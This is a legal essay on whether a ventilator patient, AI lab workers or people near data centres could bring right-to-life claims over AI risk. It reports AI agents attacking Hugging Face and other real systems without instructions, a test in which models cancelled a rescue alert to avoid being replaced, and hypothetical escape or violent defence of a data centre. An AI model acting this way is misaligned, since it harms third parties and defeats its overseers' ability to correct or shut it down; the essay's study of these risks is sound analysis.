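Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had completed an attack on a much harder one, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)).

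GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test does not show that these models could break into every hospital. AISI had switched off their safeguards. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to the network than the researchers intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than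 many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). This seems particularly relevant to hospitals, which often run old software.

AI models are also getting better at cyber tasks quickly. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

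The safeguards on commercial models may not keep these abilities from criminals for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though this may not hold for the newest models.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have also attacked real systems without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The agents AISI was testing had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations",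 according to its *Incident Report*. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)).

No deaths are known to have resulted from these incidents. Common Dreams reports that the nonprofits suing AI companies in California cite recent "loss of control" incidents as evidence of danger to the public. A hospital patient who cited them in a human rights claim would still have to connect them with his own hospital. Engadget mentions, without giving a source, that an AI-powered hack disabled some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. If confirmed, this would be closer to the evidence a patient needs than any simulation, because it would show AI disabling a public service people depend on.

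### The warnings before Beslan

The most useful European case on warnings concerns the siege of School No. 1 in Beslan, in the Russian region of North Ossetia. On 1 September 2004, more than thirty armed terrorists seized the school and held over 1,000 people hostage. Many parents and younger children were there because Russian schools hold a celebration on that date. More than 330 people died.

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights examined what the authorities had known before an armed group attacked a school. Official documents from July and August had warned of a hostage-taking at a civilian site near the border between North Ossetia and Ingushetia, where the group was gathering. Several documents written after 25 August linked the attack to the start of the school year, but nobody had identified which school the group would choose.

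The judges held that this was enough to establish a real and immediate risk to "the potential target population", and that the authorities should have taken some measures to protect every school in the districts concerned. Instead, the terrorists travelled at least 35 kilometres and met only one police officer, whom they disarmed. The only officer guarding the celebration had no gun or mobile phone, and nobody had warned the parents. The Court found that Russia had breached its positive obligation to all the applicants. Gavron and Clifford (2017), in *Victims placed at the centre in Beslan School Siege Judgment*, count 409 victims whose right to life Russia had violated.

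The *Osman* test refers to identified individuals, so *Tagayeva* helps a claimant who can't say exactly who will die. But the warning has to be specific. In an earlier case about the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, the Court found no evidence that the authorities had specific advance information about the attack, and declared that part of the complaint inadmissible. Russia already knew that such groups seized public buildings, because Chechen separatists had taken hostages at a hospital in 1995 and a maternity ward in 1996, but this general knowledge wasn't enough.

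An old threat may not be enough to show that the authorities should have known of a real and immediate risk, even when it names the target. The European Court of Human Rights guide to Article 2 cites the case of a well-known writer in Azerbaijan who was stabbed to death several years after a fatwa against him. The Court did not accept that the authorities knew, or should have known, of such a risk when he was killed.

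*Tagayeva* doesn't settle who can claim before an attack, because the applicants complained afterwards. But a parent in Beslan who had applied on 31 August, the day before the attack, would have had a good case, because the authorities had information about a danger to a limited number of schools, including her child's.

### What would be an equivalent warning about a hospital?

The table compares the warnings before Beslan with the NCSC's warning of December 2026 and an invented warning about one hospital.

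| | Beslan, August 2004 | NCSC, December 2026 | Invented hospital warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Named districts | The whole country | One hospital |
| Target | A school | Organisations in general | A ventilation ward |
| When | 1 September | No date | Any time until the repair |
| Who | An armed group already gathering | Anyone with a capable model | Criminals already using the same weakness elsewhere |

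Haigh advised organisations to repair weaknesses within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they couldn't protect them. He acknowledged that only the urgency was new. The advice is sensible, but a health minister couldn't use it to identify which hospital is in danger. Similarly, if Russian officials had learned only that terrorists had better rifles, they would have had a reason to improve security everywhere, but not to guard the schools in a particular district on a particular morning.

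A general rise in what attackers can do fits better under the duty to have a regulatory framework. A state might breach that duty by leaving hospitals without security standards. But millions of patients could make the same complaint, so the breach would do little to show that any one of them is a victim.

Authorities may rarely get the kind of warning about an AI-enabled attack that Russian officials had before Beslan. Those officials knew about the plan because people had gathered in a forest to prepare it. A criminal with a capable model needs fewer accomplices, and if an AI agent attacks without instructions, there is no human plot for the police to discover. The authorities are therefore more likely to learn that a hospital has a security weakness than that somebody intends to exploit it.

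A claimant could compare such a weakness to the methane at the Turkish waste site, which could have exploded at any time. A government would answer that the methane could explode without a criminal's involvement. That answer is less convincing if criminals have already exploited the same weakness at other hospitals.

For an electricity grid, the closest equivalent would be an official finding that intruders were already inside a particular company's control system and could cut the power. A power cut would affect everyone in the area, but the people on the company's medical register could say they were the ones likely to die.

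### A patient on a ventilator

Suppose a 45-year-old man with a muscle-wasting disease has lived on a hospital's ventilation ward for two years. Without his ventilator, he would die within minutes. In November, the national cyber agency wrote to the hospital and the health ministry about a serious weakness in the system that controls the ward's ventilators. Criminals had already used it to attack two other hospitals. By January, nobody has fixed the weakness, and the patient goes to court.

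A man who depends on a ventilator could complain that the state has failed to regulate advanced AI models. This dependence would distinguish him from the general public, but he would have to prove that AI made an attack on him more likely and that national rules would reduce the danger. Any attackers might be using a foreign model, or no AI at all.

He would do better to complain that the authorities know about a weakness on his ward and haven't repaired it. A letter would then identify the danger, much as the Russian documents did, and he wouldn't have to predict who would attack or what tools they would use.

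Some invented figures show why the repair matters more to him than rules about AI. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that disables the ventilators is 1 in 10 with the weakness and 1 in 150 without it, which is the American average for any ransomware attack on a hospital. Suppose also that he would have a 1 in 5 chance of dying in such an attack, and that half of these attacks depend on AI.

| Measure | Yearly chance of an attack | His yearly risk of death |
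|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| A rule that stops every AI-enabled attack | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Repair of the weakness | 1 in 150 | 1 in 750 |

The repair would protect him far more than even a perfect rule about AI would. The state also controls the repair if the hospital is public, whereas the AI company may be in California.

He would probably satisfy both parts of the high-intensity test, if a court applied it. The danger to him is severe, and he can't reduce it himself, whereas the Swiss women could close their blinds and shop early in the day. The government might say that the ventilators would keep running if the network failed, or that nurses could keep him breathing by hand. These are good objections, but an engineer and a doctor could examine the ward and tell the court whether they were true.

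The Court's approach to health care raises a harder objection. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017), it held that poor treatment in a hospital doesn't usually breach the state's duty to protect life if the state has proper rules in place. One exception is a structural failure in hospital services that the authorities knew or should have known about, and that denies a patient life-saving emergency treatment. The government would call the unrepaired weakness an isolated mistake at one hospital, and the patient would reply that the ministry also received the letter and did nothing.

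Reasonable efforts also satisfy the duty to act on a specific danger, even if they fail. If the hospital moved him to another ward while engineers worked on the repair, he would probably lose his case, though he would already have most of what he wanted.

He could still use evidence about AI. AISI's results and the NCSC's advice would help him argue that two months was far too long to leave a known weakness unrepaired, and the government would struggle to dispute warnings from its own experts. The judges in *Tagayeva* similarly treated the earlier hostage-takings as background that made a specific warning more alarming.

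But the claim would then cover only one ward, where an attack might kill a few dozen people. To make it about catastrophic AI risk, he would have to extend it to every hospital or the whole electricity grid. The letter would no longer help him, because it describes a weakness in one place, and he would again have to prove what AI was likely to do.

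## Do workers at AI laboratories have a stronger claim?

The ventilator patient had little evidence of what AI was likely to do. Workers at AI laboratories know more about this than almost anyone, and some have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. They might also be in more danger than others, and they have a legal relationship with their employer that strangers don't have.

To count as a victim, a worker would have to show that the job itself is dangerous. The judge in Honolulu told Tamlyn Hunt that his expertise was not an injury, and a worker's inside information isn't one either.

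### Asbestos in a Maltese dockyard

In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), 18 former employees of a state-owned ship repair yard, and the family of another, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Malta had failed to protect the workers from asbestos. For decades the men had broken open insulation on ships, which released fibres into the air they breathed. The yard gave them poor-quality masks.

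The Court held that Malta's government knew or should have known about the dangers of asbestos by the early 1970s, though Malta said they became known internationally only in the late 1970s. British medical journals had long been publishing research on asbestos, and Malta's superintendent of public health had a legal duty to keep up with such work. The judges added that the dangers could be known even though only 35 countries had ratified the international asbestos convention. Somebody suing over AI could make the same argument against a government that pointed to the lack of a treaty.

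One of the men, Mr Attard, left the yard in 1974 and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a rare cancer linked to asbestos. The Court found that Malta had breached his right to life under Article 2. It refused to apply Article 2 to the 18 men who were still alive. All but one had damaged lungs, which made them prone to the same cancer, but their conditions were not life-threatening and would not inevitably lead to the cancer. They won under Article 8, the right to private life.

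This is discouraging for a right-to-life claim brought before anyone dies, because the hazard was already inside these men's bodies. The Court may have become less strict since then. In the Italian waste case of 2025, long residence in a polluted area was enough for Article 2 to apply.

The 18th man, Francis Dyer, had no sign of disease but still won under Article 8. He received €1,000, while most of the others received €9,000. His is the closest these cases come to a successful claim before any illness, although the Court did not discuss him separately when it held that Article 8 applied. But he had breathed the same air as his colleagues for years and remained at risk of the same cancer.

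### The divers' secret tables

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) concerned seven former divers in the North Sea oil industry. A diver who returns to normal pressure too quickly can suffer serious injury, so diving companies used tables that set how fast divers returned. Tables that allowed a faster return saved money, and the companies kept them secret, according to the Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway*.

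In 1984 Norway's Petroleum Directorate compared the decompression tables and found that, for a dive to 1,000 feet, the slowest allowed nearly a week more for decompression than the fastest. It called the difference "disturbing" but did not warn the divers. All seven became disabled, and the Court thought it very likely that decompression sickness had contributed.

The Court held, by five votes to two, that Norway had breached Article 8 by not ensuring that the divers received essential information about the tables. It rejected Norway's arguments that this duty did not extend to occupational risks or to risks that had not yet materialised. It also treated scientific disagreement about the long-term effects as a reason for caution, which would help an AI claimant whose government cited disagreement as a reason to wait. But it found nothing else wrong with Norway's efforts to protect the divers,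 and saw no separate issue under the right to life.

AI companies also hold safety information that they may want to keep secret, such as results of tests for dangerous abilities. An engineer on one team may not know what another team's model did in testing. She could argue that the state should require the company to tell her.

The comparison holds for secrecy, but a diver could learn from a decompression table what the next dive might do to his own body. An engineer who sees a test showing that a model could help make a pathogen learns about a danger to the public, so her neighbour has about as much reason as she does to want the result.

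### What in an AI laboratory resembles asbestos?

Very little about the work gives people at AI laboratories a stronger claim. Most of them work at computers in ordinary offices, and the models usually run in data centres elsewhere. A company that tests a model's biological advice in a real laboratory exposes the people there to hazards, but biologists have always faced those hazards. People who review violent material all day can suffer psychological harm, which is serious but isn't a catastrophe.

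An AI system might also harm its developers because they can switch it off. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in an invented scenario in which an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Many of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. A worker could cite the test as evidence that a system might attack staff first, but it is much weaker evidence than X-rays showing lung damage in 17 men.

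If an AI system escaped control and killed everyone, it would hardly matter who died first. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of this above 10% within a decade, but his own risk is the same as that of somebody who has never used a computer.

The legal relationship doesn't help much either. Malta owned the dockyard and Norway authorised the dives, so each state was closely involved in the work, whereas European states don't own the leading AI laboratories or license their training runs. Private ownership wouldn't defeat a claim, since the duty to protect life covers private activities too. National law also requires employers to provide a safe workplace, but that duty concerns the dangers of doing the job, and a worker would still have to identify one.

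### Attacks on staff

Some laboratory staff face a danger that most people don't. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the authorities allege Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. They say he set a gate alight, went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down.

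Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and other offences, and the city's district attorney called the attack an "extreme danger" to people who work for Altman's company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026).

A threat like this fits the *Osman* test far better than AI risk does. If police in London learned that a man planned to burn down a particular laboratory, its staff could say the authorities knew of a real and immediate risk to them. General hostility to AI companies would not be enough. The European Court of Human Rights guide to Article 2 contrasts successful claims by people under threat with one by Selahattin Demirtaş, a Turkish politician who complained that a newspaper article had put his life at risk. The Court was not persuaded that the threat was serious enough.

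But a worker who won such a case would get police protection rather than rules for AI models. The accused man had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). People who fear AI might attack a laboratory even if its models were safe. A saboteur could conceivably make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by disabling a model's safeguards, but that would endanger everyone, not only the staff.

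### Workers accept the risk, add to it and can leave

A government could raise all three objections, but only the last has much to do with victim status.

Malta argued that anyone who worked in a shipyard would know the hazards. The judges answered that this contrasted starkly with its claim that the government had long been unaware of them. Malta also said that workers could get a special allowance for handling asbestos, but it didn't show that these men had received one. In the Norwegian case, the country's supreme court had already held that the divers could not have accepted a risk of injuries they didn't know about.

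An AI researcher who has signed a public warning can't say she didn't know about the danger, though a cook in the company canteen might be able to. Whether a worker accepted the danger affects what the state owed her, which is a question for the merits, but it doesn't reduce her risk of being killed in an accident.

A worker's contribution to the danger should also affect only the merits of her claim, not whether she counts as a victim. A judge may have little sympathy for a researcher who makes models more powerful, and may award her less compensation, while one who works on safeguards can say that she is trying to reduce the risk. But both would die in the catastrophe they describe. A government might still argue that people can't be victims of a danger they are paid to create, and a court that disliked the claim might agree.

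A researcher's ability to leave matters because the high-intensity test requires an applicant to have a pressing need for individual protection. The four Swiss women lost partly because they could take reasonable precautions against heat. Similarly, a researcher endangered by working in a particular building could resign and be safe. Resigning would not help if the danger would kill her wherever she worked, but then her job isn't what exposes her to it.

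This dilemma does not arise with asbestos, because leaving the job does not undo the exposure. Attard died 32 years after leaving the dockyard. For a similar claim, a laboratory worker would have to face a danger that came from her job and remained after she left. Violence might qualify, since an attacker could still target a former executive, but an AI system that threatened all of humanity would not.

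### Which workers could sue a European state?

An engineer in San Francisco can't complain to the European Court of Human Rights about the United Kingdom's failure to regulate AI, because she is outside the UK's jurisdiction. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London could, whatever her nationality. An engineer at Mistral AI in Paris would have to bring her complaint against France.

A claim in Zurich is less promising, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have announced offices there. Switzerland can regulate what their staff do in Zurich, but it has little power over a model trained and run in the United States. The United Kingdom has more control over DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. That would help a DeepMind employee show that British rules could reduce the danger, but it would help any other Londoner just as much.

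A witness doesn't have to live in the country concerned. The San Francisco engineer could give evidence in someone else's claim against the United Kingdom, and laboratory staff can probably contribute most as witnesses.

### What staff have said

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatories two days later, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

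A claimant could use the letter to show that the people closest to the technology think these tools still need to be developed, which bears on whether existing safeguards are adequate. The letter is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It begins by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is "not guaranteed", which is far from predicting that everybody will die. The signatories were also not defying their employers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post that endorses the letter, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

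People who resigned have been blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* adds that two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation the same month and wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all", as Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reported. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

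Some workers resign from AI laboratories for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes two departures in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril", while Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising.

These statements are harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's, since someone who has quit no longer has a product to sell. But they are mostly opinions. Chughtai supported his by citing AI's recent success in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which a judge could read about in a newspaper. A court would learn more from an employee who could describe an unpublished test result or a warning that managers had ignored.

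### Are whistleblowers protected?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

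The Act does not protect contractors. It also leaves out employees whose jobs don't involve safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report a breach of the law. The Act doesn't cover sending documents to a claimant's lawyer in London or posting them online.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider range of people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. A worker can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. She can also go public if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The Directive's example of such a danger is a risk of irreversible damage, which fits extinction-level risk well. But the Directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so it might not protect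 a worker who reported something dangerous that the AI Act allowed.

Britain is outside the Directive but protects workers who speak out if they reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that speaking out is in the public interest. This applies even if nobody has broken the law, though the rules are stricter if workers go to the press. Switzerland has no comparable statute for private companies.

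An employee in Europe who lost her job for speaking out might have a strong claim, but it would be under Article 10, the right to freedom of expression. In *Heinisch v Germany* (2011), the Court ruled in favour of a geriatric nurse whose employer had dismissed her after she reported poor care. The employee would be a victim because she had lost her job, so she wouldn't have to prove that AI was likely to kill anyone.

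Her information could be more useful in another person's right-to-life claim. The nonprofits suing AI companies in San Francisco already cite statements by current and former staff, Common Dreams reports, but quotations in a complaint are not testimony. As a witness, she could explain what she saw and answer questions about it. In a European case she should testify in the national courts, because the European Court of Human Rights seldom hears witnesses and relies heavily on the national courts' record.

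The timing and recipient of her report also matter. Suppose she tells a British regulator in March that a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment, and nobody investigates. A claimant who sues in September can say the state has known about that particular danger for six months. If she had reported it only to the European Commission, a claimant suing France would have to show that the information had reached the French authorities, or that they should have found out themselves.

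## Do people who live near data centres have a stronger claim?

AI models mostly run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that may be hundreds of kilometres from the laboratory's offices. Someone who lives beside one can show a judge on a map how close her home is to the computers. The European Court of Human Rights has often relied on such evidence to decide who may complain about a danger.

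### The land of fires

For decades, criminal gangs, businesses and residents dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it toxic, around Naples and Caserta. Italians call the area the Terra dei Fuochi, the land of fires. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had failed to protect the lives of people who lived there.

The Court decided who counted as living in the affected area by using a list of 90 municipalities, with about 2.9 million inhabitants, that Italian ministers had named between 2013 and 2015. It turned away nine applicants because they, or the relatives they complained about, had not lived in a listed municipality. Some came from towns surrounded by listed ones and argued, reasonably, that smoke crosses municipal boundaries. A committee of the Italian Senate had also said that the list was based on presumptions. The judges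 replied that the Italian authorities were better placed to define the affected area, and that there was too little evidence that the pollution had reached these applicants.

The Court did not require people inside the line to prove that the waste had made them ill, although Italy argued that nobody had shown a scientific link between the pollution and any applicant's cancer. Officials had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary inquiry reported that cancer deaths had doubled in the 35 municipalities of one Naples health authority. The state's first duty was therefore to find out how far the contamination had spread and how it was affecting people, but it had no systematic way of identifying polluted areas until 2013. Requiring the applicants to provide proof that only a proper investigation could supply would have let Italy benefit from its failure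 to investigate.

The judges also accepted that the risk was imminent, because the applicants had long lived with pollution that was "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable". *Victim or not?* (Dabrowska, 2025), a commentary for the environmental law group ClientEarth, contrasted this with the Swiss climate case. The Italians needed only to prove where they lived, while the four Swiss women had to pass the high-intensity test and failed.

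A neighbour of a data centre would prefer the Italian approach, and the Court's reasoning about uncertainty would help anyone whose government had never properly assessed the danger from AI. But Italy did not dispute that dioxins and heavy metals can kill. The uncertainty was about how they had affected each applicant. In an AI case, the parties would disagree about whether the data centre was deadly at all, and no ministry has published a list of the places that AI threatens.

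### Living near a reactor

A data centre that might one day run a dangerous model is more like a nuclear reactor than a burning rubbish tip, because the accident may never happen. People living near reactors have had much less success at the European Court of Human Rights than the Italians who lived near burning rubbish.

The European Court of Human Rights case *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) concerned ten people who lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station. In 1990 the operator applied to extend its licence indefinitely and produce 10% more power. The neighbours submitted several expert opinions and objected that the station had serious, irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government dismissed their objections and extended the licence for ten years. Swiss law did not allow them to appeal to a court.

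The Strasbourg case was about that missing appeal. Article 6 of the Convention entitles people to a court hearing when a dispute will decide their civil rights, and the neighbours wanted a judge to review the licence. They did not ask the Court to find a breach of the right to life. The Court held by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply, because the neighbours had not proved that the station exposed them personally to a threat that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

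That passage comes from the majority's reasoning in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland*, and Judge Pettiti quoted it in order to attack it. He and six other judges thought that any victim or potential victim whose protection from danger is in dispute should have access to an independent tribunal. Their objection is strong, because the majority expected the neighbours to prove an imminent danger before any court had examined their experts' evidence.

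The Court separately held, unanimously, that the ten neighbours were victims. It thought it was enough that the Swiss government had agreed to consider objections from people in the innermost emergency zone around the station. Someone living near a data centre could try the same argument if the planning authority had considered her objections, although the authority would probably have treated them as objections about noise and traffic.

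In *Athanassoglou and Others v Switzerland* (2000), people living close to another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, also failed to get a court hearing. According to the abstract on InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, they had not shown that they faced a serious, specific and imminent danger either. The judges thought that the residents were really complaining about a general danger from all nuclear power stations, and that each country should decide democratically how to regulate nuclear power. A government could likewise argue that the danger from AI is general and that each country should decide democratically how to regulate it.

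The case most directly about victim status was *Tauira and Others v France* (1995). France had resumed nuclear testing at Mururoa, an atoll in the Pacific, and people from French Polynesia complained that the tests threatened their lives. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications at the time, rejected the complaint. The applicants had to argue in detail that, because of inadequate precautions, harm to them was sufficiently probable and not too remote. Pointing to the risks inherent in nuclear energy was not enough.

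| Case | Distance from the danger | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tauira* | Mururoa is about 1,200 km from Tahiti, the main island | General risks of nuclear testing | Not victims |
| *Balmer-Schafroth* | 4 to 5 km | Expert opinions on construction defects | Victims, but no right to a court hearing |
| *Athanassoglou* | Close to the plant | Alleged safety defects | No right to a court hearing |
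| *Cannavacciuolo* | Inside a listed municipality | Decades of known dumping and reports of rising cancer rates | Victims of a breach of the right to life |

Living nearby helped the applicants in *Balmer-Schafroth* and *Cannavacciuolo*, but only those in *Cannavacciuolo* could show that something dangerous had already spread to where they lived. Some people who live near data centres can show that too, but the danger they can point to is exhaust from gas turbines rather than AI.

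### What data centres do to their neighbours now

The main example is a dispute over xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. Its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, runs the chatbot Grok. Gas turbines mounted on trailers about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, supply its electricity.

The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued the company in April 2026 for running the turbines without air permits. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported 27 turbines. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

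Earthjustice, one of the organisations representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the original 27 turbines could each year emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. It says the nearest homes are half a mile from the turbines and an elementary school is a mile away. The NAACP's later estimates, reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, are more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. These figures are allegations about potential emissions, and no court has ruled on them.

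Some residents may be more vulnerable than others. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* describes a local NAACP leader named Tipton, who already avoids smokers and fumes because of an illness.

Neighbours also complain about noise. In a proposed class action against xAI and SpaceX, residents say the data centre's power plant has reduced the value of their homes and their quality of life (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims as legally flawed (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

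Many data centres use water for cooling, which can affect local supplies, but the known violations in Southaven concern construction. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reported that state inspectors had found building work under way without the permits meant to keep debris and chemicals out of rivers and drinking water. The company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million.

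Data centres also need a lot of electricity. Environmental lawyers said the supercomputer at xAI's first Memphis site was straining the local grid. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reported in 2025 that the company was paying for a $35 million substation and an $80 million water recycling plant there.

### Where the xAI case stands

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". In June 2026, xAI asked Judge Debra Brown to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that the company disputed the NAACP's standing and that the federal government sided with the company.

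On 19 October Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it. On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she held that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the NAACP had standing under the Clean Air Act, the federal air pollution law. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction or made a final decision on whether xAI was liable.

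The turbines are still running under the state's exemption, and the regulator says Brown's order does not bind it. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported on 30 November that the federal government had asked for permission to appeal. The company plans to remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent plant, which has a permit for 41 turbines (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, 2026).

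The ruling on standing shows that it is much easier to sue over air pollution than over catastrophic AI risk. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that xAI had argued the NAACP couldn't prove direct personal injury. But Southaven residents, unlike people in Honolulu, breathe the local air, so they can show how the harm affects them differently from everyone else, which Tamlyn Hunt could not. A statute also lets citizens sue polluters, and there is no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk.

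### What could a European neighbour claim?

If a European government let a company run dozens of unlicensed turbines half a mile from people's homes, the residents would have a good claim under Article 8, which also protects the home. In *Fadeyeva v Russia* (2005), the Court ruled in favour of a woman who lived about 450 metres from a steelworks, although she couldn't prove that its emissions alone had damaged her health. Noise can also breach Article 8 if it is severe enough.

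After *Cannavacciuolo*, the residents might even have a right-to-life claim. It would be harder to win, since the Italians in that case had lived with the pollution for decades, whereas turbines that arrived in 2025 might be gone by 2027. But the residents would not have to wait until somebody developed cancer. This may be the only right-to-life claim that people living near a data centre have a realistic chance of winning before anyone dies.

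A claim over the turbines' fumes would do nothing about catastrophic AI risk, however. The neighbours would have the same claim if the company used the building to store holiday photographs, because the turbines would produce the same fumes. The claim would disappear if the company connected the building to a clean electricity supply, even if it kept training its most dangerous model there.

The neighbours could ask a court to close the data centre, which would at least interrupt the work. But a court that finds a breach over air pollution will look for a way to stop the pollution, and filters or a grid connection would do that. Even if the data centre closed, the company could copy its model's files to another one.

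### Does the danger start where the model runs?

Someone who lives next to a data centre might argue that if an AI system escapes human control, the escape will begin there. This sounds plausible because people are used to dangers that weaken with distance, such as smoke and explosions.

A software attack doesn't weaken with distance. A signal in an optical fibre travels at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so it would reach a house one kilometre from the data centre in five millionths of a second and a hospital 10,000 kilometres away in a twentieth of a second. The distance gives the hospital almost no extra time.

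When OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, they attacked Hugging Face through the internet. People who lived near the computers running the agents were in no particular danger, and Hugging Face would not have been safer on another continent. Someone who used a model to make a pathogen could also release it in a different country from the data centre that ran the model.

People who live near a data centre would be in danger first if an AI system used violence to stop anyone from shutting the data centre down. There is no evidence that any system has defended a data centre, and a system able to do so could probably also copy itself to other data centres.

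The location of a data centre affects what a state can do, since a government can inspect a building on its territory, cut off its power or attach conditions to its licence. But, as with DeepMind's headquarters in London, these powers would help any claimant in the country, not only the neighbours.

### Data centres as targets

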